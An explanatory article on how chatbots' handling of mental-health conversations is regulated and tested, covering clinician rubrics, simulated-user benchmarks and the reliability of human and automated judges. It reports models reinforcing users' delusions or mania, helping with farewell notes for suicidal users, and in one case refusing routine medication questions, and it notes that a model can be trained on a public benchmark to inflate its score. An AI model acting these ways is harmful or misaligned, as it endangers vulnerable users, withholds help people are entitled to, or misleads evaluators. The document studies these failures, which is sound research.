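The AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, which has since dropped "Harms" from its name, grew out of conversations that began in September 2025 and launched in February 2026. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition with support from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and its psychologist Mitch Prinstein, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. According to Fairplay (2026), the coalition's aims include documenting the risks of AI, informing safer design and public policy, and helping clinicians recognise and treat AI-related conditions.

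The coalition invites adults to describe, anonymously, how extended interactions with a chatbot changed their own or someone else's behaviour, mood or relationships. Such accounts can alert researchers to problems nobody has thought to measure. They cannot show how common a problem is, because people who notice a dramatic change are much more likely to write in than people who notice nothing. They also cannot show that the chatbot caused the change.

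Surveys avoid the first of those difficulties if the sample is good. Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state and found that more than half were using chatbots. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that roughly two to four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A company's usage records could show how long those children spend with a chatbot, but not whether they prefer it to their classmates.

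The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026, according to its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). The organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Lawyers, parents and advocacy groups also came, according to Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026). One speaker was Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters.

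Participants agreed on seven areas that need research: mental illness, cognition, social relationships, emotion and identity, dependency, how people form beliefs, and child development. These cover most of psychology, so the list is little help to a funder choosing what to study next. The practical commitments may matter more. The group plans to share research infrastructure, keep a literature review up to date and coordinate funding. Policy, legal and public health organisations also promised to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing, although no company has to use the results.

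Researchers can be independent of AI companies without being neutral. Several of the coalition's supporters campaign for regulation, and the coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Researchers in such a coalition may feel pressure to find harm, just as a company's advisers may feel pressure to find its product acceptable. If both groups published their data and methods, others could check for these biases.

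University teams can stay further from both camps, though many accept company money. In December 2026 the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University announced a study of protections for people who use chatbots for companionship and emotional support. Google is supporting it with an unrestricted gift of $100,000, which normally means that the donor has no say over the findings. The three leaders specialise in technology law, human-computer interaction and AI ethics, according to the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026). This interdisciplinary project on emotional support therefore has no clinician among its leaders.

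The European doctoral network alignAI tries to start the collaboration earlier, by training young researchers in it. Its projects concern language models in mental health, online news and education. One doctoral candidate with a background in psychology evaluates mental health chatbots. In an interview with the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, the candidate describes this as "a bit like quality-checking a digital therapist". The aim is to identify ethical risks in existing tools and help write standards for better ones.

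Julia Li, writing for the same institute, recommends design methods that combine conceptual, empirical and technical work and repeat all three as a project develops. For a mental health chatbot, a team might begin by defining what it means to respect a patient's independence. It would then ask patients whether the chatbot's replies do so, change the system, and revise the definition if their answers showed that the team had misunderstood something. A company council that meets after the main decisions have been made cannot easily work like this. But a doctoral project takes years, and companies may replace the model it studies several times before it ends. The network's most lasting product may be its researchers, some of whom could later join companies or regulators.

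Some organisations bring companies and outsiders together for a few days at a time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, held a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office with staff from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, mental health organisations, and people who had experienced self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Partnership on AI's *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* explains that the organisers chose suicide and self-injury partly because there was strong agreement about the stakes and clearer guidance. That was a sensible place to start, but it left out subjects on which clinicians have less guidance, such as emotional reliance (an attachment to a model that crowds out relationships, obligations or well-being).

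eMHIC's *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health* describes two similar meetings, which included Stanford academics, several AI companies, government representatives and members of a youth board. Meetings like these let rival companies hear the same advice at the same time. They also let each company go home and ignore it.

### What the law requires

Legislators could change this by requiring clinical input. More than 1,000 mental health professionals, most of them practising clinicians, have signed an open letter calling for safeguards on AI companions that minors use. Laws in three US states differ widely in how they treat clinical expertise.

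California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

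The bill does not define "evidence-based" or require a clinician to choose the method. This matters because the best-established measures are interviews and questionnaires, in which someone asks a person directly about suicidal thoughts, while a chatbot company is more likely to use software that looks for signs of such thoughts in ordinary messages. Evidence that a questionnaire works does not show that the software does, even if it uses the same categories.

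Utah's House Bill 452, from 2025, explicitly mentions clinicians but gives companies an incentive to involve them rather than requiring it. It applies to chatbots that a supplier presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. The supplier gains a legal defence against some claims if it has a written policy that meets the statute's conditions. The conditions include involving licensed mental health therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and testing it before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output is no riskier for a user than therapy with a licensed therapist.

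Illinois gives clinicians actual authority. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, also from 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Clinicians can therefore veto the use of AI's plans in an individual patient's care, but they cannot veto the release of a model. The law also does little for people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot that isn't offered as therapy.

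European law is less specific about who must take part. Li interprets the European Union's AI Act as a call for experts in human behaviour to work with technical experts, and points to seven principles that include human oversight and societal well-being. But the principles are non-binding, according to the Act's preamble, and do not mention clinicians. Li also acknowledges the criticism that organisations may respond to binding rules by working out how to make their technology look morally acceptable instead of consulting anyone. A clause requiring "clinical input" would have the same problem, because a company could satisfy it by briefing a council and then doing what it had already planned, as OpenAI did in January 2026.

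## How is clinical judgement turned into a test?

A company can ignore its clinical advisers more easily than a bad test result, especially if outsiders can rerun the test. But clinicians mostly judge an AI's replies case by case, from experience they may find hard to put into words. To make a test, they have to write that judgement down, and computer scientists have to build a procedure that applies it thousands of times without a clinician present.

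Clinicians can turn their judgement into a test in two main ways. They can write a rubric for a particular conversation, and a judge uses it to grade the model's next reply. They can also define behaviours that would be good or bad in any conversation. Engineers then have a simulated user talk with the model, and an automated judge looks for those behaviours in the transcript. OpenAI uses both methods, and its safety report on two of its models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on each kind of test.

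### A rubric for one conversation

Medical tests of language models used to consist largely of multiple-choice exam questions. A model can do well on those and still give a poor answer to a new mother who writes that her baby would be better off without her. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses realistic health conversations instead, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

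The work goes in this order:

1. Developers and physicians put together a fictional conversation that ends with a message from the user.
2. A physician lists what a good reply to that message would contain and what would make a reply harmful. Each item has to be specific enough for a yes-or-no verdict.
3. The physician gives each item points, positive for good content and negative for harmful content, with larger numbers for what matters more.
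4. Engineers show the conversation to the model and save its reply.
5. An automated judge takes the criteria one at a time and decides whether the reply meets each of them.
6. A program calculates the score.

Clinical knowledge enters mainly at steps 2 and 3. After that, the procedure can run on any number of models without a physician. Research psychologists have no set role in the procedure, but their concern with construct validity matters a good deal.

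The scoring rule is:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets / total of the positive points available

Take the man who believes that his neighbours are sending signals through his radiator and who can no longer sleep. A psychiatrist might write these four criteria for a reply to him:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges that he is frightened and exhausted | +8 |
| Asks how long he has gone without sleep and whether he feels in danger | +5 |
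| Suggests someone he could speak to today, such as a doctor or a relative | +4 |
| Confirms that the neighbours are sending signals | −9 |

The positive points add up to 8 + 5 + 4 = 17. A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 13/17, or 0.76. If it also confirms the delusion, it loses nine points and scores 4/17, or 0.24.

The weights partly solve a problem that Stade and colleagues raised, which is that a plain count of errors gives a missed mention of suicide the same weight as a forgotten name. Here, one harmful sentence loses more points than all the sympathy earned. But a curt reply that only tells the man to ring his doctor meets just the third criterion and also scores 4/17, although it is merely unhelpful and the harmful reply could make him worse.

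Averaging across replies can also hide a rare bad one. If a model gives ten such users the 0.76 reply nine times and the delusion-confirming reply once, its average is 0.71, only 0.05 lower than if it had given the 0.76 reply every time. To notice the tenth reply, readers need to see how often replies met the negative criteria, as well as the average.

The rule also favours thorough replies, because anything a reply includes can earn points, but it loses points only for things a physician thought to penalise. When OpenAI announced HealthBench, it said that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark", as quoted by HTN. That may be true of the benchmark, but a model can cover ten points in a few seconds, while a doctor writing to a patient tends to pick the two that matter, and a man who has not slept for days may take in only one. A physician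 can add a criterion that penalises long replies, but only if they foresee the need for it.

### How much of a health score concerns mental health?

AI companies now quote HealthBench scores when they release models. The benchmark does not label its conversations by medical specialty, so readers might mistake a high score earned on other kinds of question for evidence of skill in psychiatry. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the conversations about mental health and graded 20 models on those alone.

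The researchers first had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort all 5,000 conversations by relevance. Three clinicians (a physician, a clinical social worker and a counsellor) then reviewed the 641 it had marked as relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected. The clinicians were not told which ones the model had rejected. They decided that 9 of the 150, or 6%, belonged in the set. This exceeded the researchers' limit of 5%, so the researchers studied what the model had missed, wrote a broader rubric and searched the rejected conversations again. The second search added 14 conversations, for a final set of 610.

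Hiding rejected items among the accepted ones is an easy way to check what an automated filter misses, and other teams could copy it. The stopping rule was less reliable. The researchers stopped after the second round, when the clinicians accepted 1 of 25 hidden rejects (4%), but one more acceptance would have raised the rate to 8% and kept the search going. Applying the first round's 6% to all 4,359 conversations that the model had rejected gives about 260 missed, though with a sample of 150 the real number could be half that or nearly double. The clinicians recovered only a small part of them. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that some are probably still missing, but note that the clinicians' standard for relevance was liberal.

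The content of the 610 is more important for anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe. The largest group, 112 conversations, concerns mental health during pregnancy and after birth. Another 84 are about anxiety and 69 about psychiatric medication. Only 19 are mainly about suicide or self-harm. Suppose that a model averages 0.6 throughout and then drops to zero on all 19. Its overall score falls by:

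19 × 0.6 / 610 ≈ 0.019

The margin of error on the leading model's score is about ±0.02. A model could therefore get nothing right in any of the conversations about suicide, and someone who saw only its final score might not notice.

The five leading models (Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close together to rank with confidence. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176 on the full set and zero on the 119 hardest conversations. HealthBench reports negative averages as zero, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's penalties on those conversations evidently cancelled out the points it earned.

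However, Flathers and colleagues found that in three companies' series of models, the newest model they tested scored lower than the one before. The drop was marginal for GPT but clear for Kimi, from 0.627 for K2.6 to 0.568 for K3. They conclude that models do not automatically get better at mental health conversations as their general ability improves. Another possible explanation is that some newer models write shorter replies, which meet fewer criteria without being worse for the user. The scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

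Two further results affect how to read any score of this kind. The researchers used three automated judges from different companies, and all three put the 20 models in nearly the same order. But they were not equally strict. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 0.12 higher on average than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, which is more than the difference between the first and the fifteenth model in the ranking. Two companies' scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge graded both. (Whether automated judges agree with clinicians is a separate matter. Three judges can share a mistake.)

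The other result is that Claude Opus 5 returned an empty reply to 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests that a clinician might send about a patient. An empty reply gets no points, so it counts as a very bad answer on HealthBench. That is right for a nurse who needs to check a dose, but refusing some other requests could be sensible. Flathers and colleagues decline to say what the right refusal policy would be.

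### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI has since made a rubric test for mental health alone. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 23 September 2026) describes an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria, so they revealed little about how models handle the stress, family trouble and difficult decisions that people also bring to them.

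According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, and experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for them. The conversations range from everyday difficulties through high-risk situations to emergencies. The users include teenagers, adults and people caring for someone else.

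That is about twice as many conversations as Flathers and colleagues found in HealthBench, and experts in the field chose the criteria. But there are only about 4.3 criteria per conversation, less than half as many as in HealthBench, so each verdict affects the score more. In the example of the man and his radiator, which has four criteria, wrongly marking a reply as confirming the delusion lowers the score by 9/17, or 0.53. Over a thousand conversations, such errors partly cancel out if they are random, but not if the judge keeps misreading the same kind of sentence.

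The wider range of situations also makes it harder for clinicians to agree on criteria. They broadly agree on what to do when someone says they have taken an overdose, but much less on what to say to someone who wonders whether to stop speaking to their mother, and therapists from different schools might write opposite criteria. If OpenAI had spread 80 experts evenly over 19 languages, each language would have had about four, which is few people to represent everyone who speaks Spanish or Arabic. That is still an improvement on the review behind HealthBench-Psych, whose English-speaking clinicians needed machine translation to read 123 of the conversations.

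OpenAI also wrote the test it uses on its own models. Two weeks after publishing MentalHealthBench, it included the benchmark in the safety report on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and later in October in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Because the benchmark is open, a rival or a university can check the criteria and run them on any model. But a developer can also train a model on the published conversations, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the test.

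### Letting the conversation run

A rubric test grades one reply to a fixed conversation, so it cannot show how a model's replies change what the user says next. Suppose a model suggests that the man with the radiator record the signals. He comes back the next evening with an hour of recordings and says he can hear a pattern in them. A rubric test can include that second evening only if someone has written it beforehand, and then the model being tested has to deal with the effects of earlier replies it did not write.

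In a test with a simulated user, the model's replies affect the rest of the conversation. Clinicians help to describe the user: what has happened to them, what they believe, what they will say at once and what they will mention only if asked. Engineers turn the description into instructions for the simulated user. Nobody knows in advance what either side will write, so a rubric can't be prepared for that exact exchange. Instead, the clinicians define general behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, precisely enough for an automated judge to recognise them in any transcript. They then grade some of the transcripts themselves to check the judge.

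*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, had two joint leads. One ran the clinical side, convening a panel of interested groups, leading work on the rubric and the patient descriptions, and recruiting clinicians to rate transcripts. The other designed the software, including the platform on which the clinicians entered their ratings. Six raters trained and calibrated with the rubric, because a definition that seems obvious to its author may mean something else to a colleague. Other contributors drew on lived experience or on running services. The company Kivira Health paid for the engineering and had staff among the authors, so the project was not wholly independent of industry.

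Research psychologists have a larger role here than in a rubric test. They are used to studying qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's sense of control over their life, by agreeing on observable signs of them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, applies this method to chatbots by turning concepts from experts and 26 existing benchmarks into metrics. Each metric pairs a behaviour that a judge can look for with a label marking that behaviour as good or bad for people. "Supports the user's independence" is too vague to grade, but a judge can decide whether a model asked what the user had already tried before it offered a solution.

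The project has 809 such metrics and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, or six per model on each metric. That is enough to compare models across a whole area, such as learning or relationships, but far too few to show much about one model on one metric, because a single odd conversation moves the result by 17 percentage points.

### Transluce's evaluation

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published the most extensive independent test with simulated users so far. Its 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them to be difficult. They talked with 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The test included more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each user talked with each variant about four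 times.

This repetition is a major advantage of the method over real conversations, because no two people have the same crisis and nobody can go through the same one again with a different chatbot. A simulated user can present the same crisis to all 77 variants, and a bad reply harms no one.

Automated judges graded the transcripts for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and checked with more than 30 clinical experts. The experts came from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours have effects on people in crisis that are well understood clinically. Transluce classes the other seven as exploratory, because they are less clear-cut and the team came across them during the evaluation. Readers who doubt an exploratory definition can set those results aside and still use the rest.

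OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic. No outsider could have obtained this information alone, so Transluce depended on two of the companies it was evaluating. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also published the transcripts, user descriptions and rubrics, so critics who think a definition is too lenient can regrade the same conversations with a stricter one.

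Transluce's main finding was that newer models reinforced delusions or mania much less often than older ones. Three older models, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, did so in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Transluce also found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users to reach other people.

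The range between models, from 2% to 36%, matters as much as the improvement. A user who is becoming manic has no practical way to tell whether a model will almost never encourage the mania or will do so in a third of such conversations. Some developers have reduced the rate to a few per cent, so the others cannot easily argue that current methods can't do better than a third.

Transluce tested the older models through the developer API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software, because companies had already removed those models from their apps. It tested the newer models the same way, so the comparison between generations is fair. But the older models may have had different instructions and safeguards in the apps, so the figures of 69% to 82% may not match what people experienced in ChatGPT in 2024 or 2025.

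Transluce compared current models in the consumer apps and through the API, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from the banners that show crisis resources, the apps did not seem to make models safer for most of the behaviours tested. This suggests that tests through the API, the only kind most evaluators can run, can reflect what users see. It also means that the apps may offer less protection than parents assume.

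### The short story problem

Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models were still willing to help with creative writing when details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide. The few remaining cases in which models gave practical help with preparing for death were often similar, such as helping with farewell notes to family.

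Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that she has a sister called Anna and has just given away her dog. Fifteen messages later, she asks for a short story in which a woman writes a last letter to her sister Anna. Taken alone, the request is ordinary, since novelists often write such letters. A clinician who had followed the whole conversation would stop and ask about it, but a model that has learned to be a good writing assistant may just help with the letter.

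Transluce rightly calls this a grey area. A model that refuses to write about suicide fails novelists, bereaved people and users who write to cope. Asking the woman whether the story is about her seems better than refusing or complying, but a definition that requires the question every time would make the model useless for fiction. Somebody has to decide how many details must match before the model should ask, and little clinical research can guide that decision because therapists seldom write stories for their patients.

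An open-ended test can also reveal problems that the author of a rubric didn't think of. Transluce's team noticed the creative writing problem while running the evaluation and could then define and measure it.

### Why other evaluations look worse

Chatbots did worse in other tests. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) used a framework designed with clinical psychologists to test 12 leading models in therapy conversations with simulated patients. Every model averaged below 4 out of 6. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. The table compares the main results.

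| Evaluation | Who talks to the models | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flathers and colleagues | Nobody; 610 fixed conversations, 20 models | Share of rubric points earned | Leading five models between 0.61 and 0.63 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Simulated patients, 12 models | Quality of support, out of 6 | All models below 4 on average |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Simulated users with varied needs, ten models | Whether good behaviours appear and bad ones do not | Good behaviours shown in 68.7% of evaluations, bad ones avoided in 53.1% |
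| Transluce | Simulated users in crisis, 77 variants | How often each of 14 behaviours occurs | Newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations |

Much of the disagreement between MindEval and Transluce is only apparent, partly because they tested different models. MindEval dates from November 2025, while the newest models Transluce tested came out in July 2026. If models improved as much in between as Transluce's results suggest, newer models might well score higher on MindEval.

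Tests also differ in their users. In MindEval, models did worse when patients had severe symptoms and when conversations were longer. The same model can therefore score better if the evaluator chooses milder patients or stops sooner, so a result is hard to interpret without a description of the users and the length of the conversations.

The tests differ most in what counts as success. Pombal and colleagues test whether a model is good at supporting someone, which is a higher bar than not making things worse. A model that answers a depressed man's every message with a list of coping strategies would pass a test for reinforcing delusions or encouraging suicide, but a psychologist grading the quality of support would mark it down. Pombal and colleagues found particular weaknesses in styles of communication peculiar to AI.

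The 53.1% in the table is also less alarming than it looks, because it includes behaviours unrelated to psychosis. The weakest area for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues was learning and skill development, where models avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 16.3% of evaluations. Emotional support was among the common strengths. A model that writes a pupil's essay instead of helping the pupil write it lowers the average, and this may be a real harm, but of a different kind. One finding does agree with Transluce's. The ten models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided bad behaviour, but by only 15.9 in how often they showed good behaviour. Companies apparently agree more on what a helpful reply looks like than on what a model should not do.

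Models can make referrals more often than before and still not often enough. Results may also depend on whether the model is tested through an app or the API. Transluce found that resource banners were the main safety difference between the two. A test that scores only the model's own words will miss a helpline number that an app shows in a banner. Counting referrals also cannot show whether a banner helps users as much as a sentence in the conversation.

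### What simulation cannot show

A simulated conversation shows how a model behaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises among real users. Multiplying Transluce's percentages by the number of people who use ChatGPT would therefore not give a valid estimate of real cases.

Nor can a few hundred conversations rule out a rare failure. Imagine that a model gets through 600 simulated conversations about suicide without once encouraging it, which is slightly fewer than Transluce's average for each variant. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its true rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n. Here that is 3/600, or 0.5%. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 implied that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent:

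0.005 × 1,200,000 = 6,000 people a week

The real number would probably be much lower, because testers choose harder cases than most users present, but a perfect test result would not rule out the higher one. The limit is even looser because the same simulated users appear repeatedly in the 600 conversations, so the conversations are not fully independent.

A language model may not realistically play a person in crisis, because developers train models to write clearly and to cooperate. People in a psychotic episode may write in fragments, change the subject, or disappear for days and return convinced that the chatbot is part of a plot. A simulated user may also explain its feelings more readily than a frightened teenager would, which makes the tested model's task easier. Transluce's use of anonymised data from real conversations should reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because a record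 of what people typed leaves out whatever they chose not to mention.

Twenty messages are also too few to show the slow harms that concern Williams and colleagues, such as withdrawing from friends. Engineers could simulate months of contact, but they would have to specify how the chatbot's advice changes the user's life between conversations, and nobody knows that yet.

Finally, a simulated user has no condition that could improve or worsen. If it writes "thank you, I feel calmer now", its instructions and training made that text likely. A real person may write the same words because they feel calmer, because they want to end the conversation, or because they have made a decision they do not intend to discuss. Finding out which requires following up with real people after they close the app.

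## What happens when the experts disagree?

Whether clinicians write a rubric or grade transcripts, the test depends on their judgment, and they can disagree. In October 2025, OpenAI reported inter-rater agreement of 71% to 77% when its clinicians rated answers about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide as desirable or undesirable, which means two clinicians disagreed on roughly one answer in four.

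OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that most major papers on RLHF give no measure of agreement.

### How much of the agreement is luck?

Two people who ticked boxes at random would also agree on some answers. Suppose two clinicians grade the same 100 answers, each calls 70 of them acceptable, and they agree on 74:

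| | Second clinician accepts | Second clinician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician accepts | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| First clinician rejects | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If each had handed out 70 acceptances at random, both would have accepted 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both would have rejected 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would have agreed on 58% without reading anything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from there towards perfect agreement:

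kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If each clinician had accepted only 50 answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

The table is more worrying than the 74% agreement figure because the second clinician accepted 13 of the 30 answers that the first rejected. When bad answers are rare, raw agreement can be high even if clinicians completely disagree about which ones are bad. If two clinicians each reject ten answers out of 100, with no overlap, they still agree on 80. Their 80% agreement is higher than OpenAI's 74% but below the 82% expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.11.

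OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as "fair" without giving a kappa or the share of answers they rejected. If they accepted 70%, as in the example, agreement of 71% to 77% would mean a kappa between 0.31 and 0.45. The word "fair" does not narrow this range much, because scales define it differently. On one common scale it covers 0.21 to 0.40. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses that scale for surgeons reading scans and describes its categories as arbitrary. On the scale that Jafari and colleagues use for a related statistic, "fair" starts at 0.40 and anything lower is poor.

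Kappa has its own weakness, because its value depends on how one defines chance agreement, the agreement expected if clinicians were guessing. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* sets out several definitions. In the simplest, each rater tosses a fair coin, and the kappa for the table above would be 0.48 instead of 0.38. A company could avoid the argument over definitions by publishing the whole table.

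### Can a language model stand in for clinicians?

An automated judge does most of the grading in a large test, and researchers compare its grades with clinicians' grades for a sample. If the clinicians' grades are unreliable, this check is unreliable too.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) carried out such a check for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The mental health company Spring Health developed the test and employed the researchers. Simulated users with ten different profiles, from no suicide risk to immediate risk, had 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians trained with the rubric, and three of them rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. They judged whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive,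 and stayed within the limits of an AI. On each point they could choose "best practice", "high potential for harm", a middle rating for replies that fell short but were unlikely to hurt anyone, or a fourth option if the point did not apply.

Any two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. With four ratings to choose from, they would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows for more than two raters. This is far better than the 77% in OpenAI's announcement, which is raw agreement between two options.

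The automated judge, GPT-4o, did about as well as another clinician on the team would have. It agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81, but comparison with a majority can make a judge look better than an equally accurate clinician. If three clinicians and a judge each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, the judge will agree with any one clinician 68% of the time but with the majority 74% of the time, because the majority outvotes some individual mistakes. When Bentley and colleagues instead counted the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports the same effect in tests that include summaries of computer code, where comparing judges with pooled human verdicts often made them appear to match or beat people.

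For a safety test, the dangerous cases that a judge misses matter more than its overall agreement with clinicians. A majority of the clinicians found high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and each of the four models used as judges missed between 16 and 24 of these. Agreement with the clinicians also seemed weaker when users only hinted at suicidal thoughts, although the groups were small. A chatbot is also most likely to overlook the risk in those conversations.

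When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because the scoring rule gives the worst rating for a single serious fault, so clinicians who differ over one sentence can end up at opposite ends of the scale. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *VERA-MH* that asks the judge up to 35 narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions, one at a time. They report that this structure made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the judge.

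But narrow questions also settle in advance some matters on which clinicians might differ. Under VERA-MH, clinicians have to mark a chatbot down if it never reminds the user that it is an AI, even if they find such reminders cold and pointless. High agreement therefore shows that trained clinicians can apply the same rules, even if they would have written different ones. All six raters also worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' shared culture and approach to risk may have raised agreement.

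In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller version of this approach for psychosis. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people answered the questions for 64 replies, with a kappa of 0.80, and then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one verdict for each. Of three automated judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to those verdicts, with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote among the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

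That vote was almost perfect on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help (0.97), but poor on whether it had embellished the delusion (0.34). A mention of a doctor is easy to spot, but to recognise embellishment the judge has to work out what the user already believed and what the reply added. The two human raters had no clinical training, so the study shows how well a judge can follow criteria that clinicians helped to write, compared with careful laypeople. It did not test whether clinicians reading the same replies would have agreed with the judge or the raters.

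### When the judge is too generous

Automated judges do worse when the questions are broader. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist on the forum and three from language models, and five professionals rated each of the 400 answers. The raters agreed well on qualities such as empathy and factual consistency, with alphas between 0.72 and 0.83.

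Nine language models then graded the same answers by the same criteria. Most gave higher scores than the professionals had, and all gave every source the best possible marks for avoiding toxic language, even where professionals had objected to something. Li and colleagues also checked whether the models caught individual sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most of the models found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences, and none reliably found unauthorised medical advice.

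One of their arguments is weaker. They stress that every judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4, while the professionals ranked it below. But the professionals rated the two almost equally, with average scores of 3.26 and 3.28 out of 5.

In a second experiment, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a specific drug, and five others checked nine models' answers. Of the automated judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the professionals' verdicts most often, 74% of the time, yet it was one of the worst at finding faults. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real, was only 0.41. The best F1 score, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 0.50, which is still poor. Raw agreement is misleading here, as it is between two clinicians, because a judge that rarely reports faults will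 match the experts on nearly all the answers that have none.

The largest comparison is MentalAlign-70k, from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026). It was built from 1,000 conversations, each with ten possible replies. Four automated judges each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings per judge. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the same replies.

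All four judges overrated empathy, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on average. If a judge adds about the same amount to every model's score, researchers can subtract it, but they cannot correct a judge that ranks the models in the wrong order. The judges' rankings were close to the experts' on guidance and informativeness, with reliability between 0.85 and 0.95, but reliability on safety was only 0.26 to 0.69.

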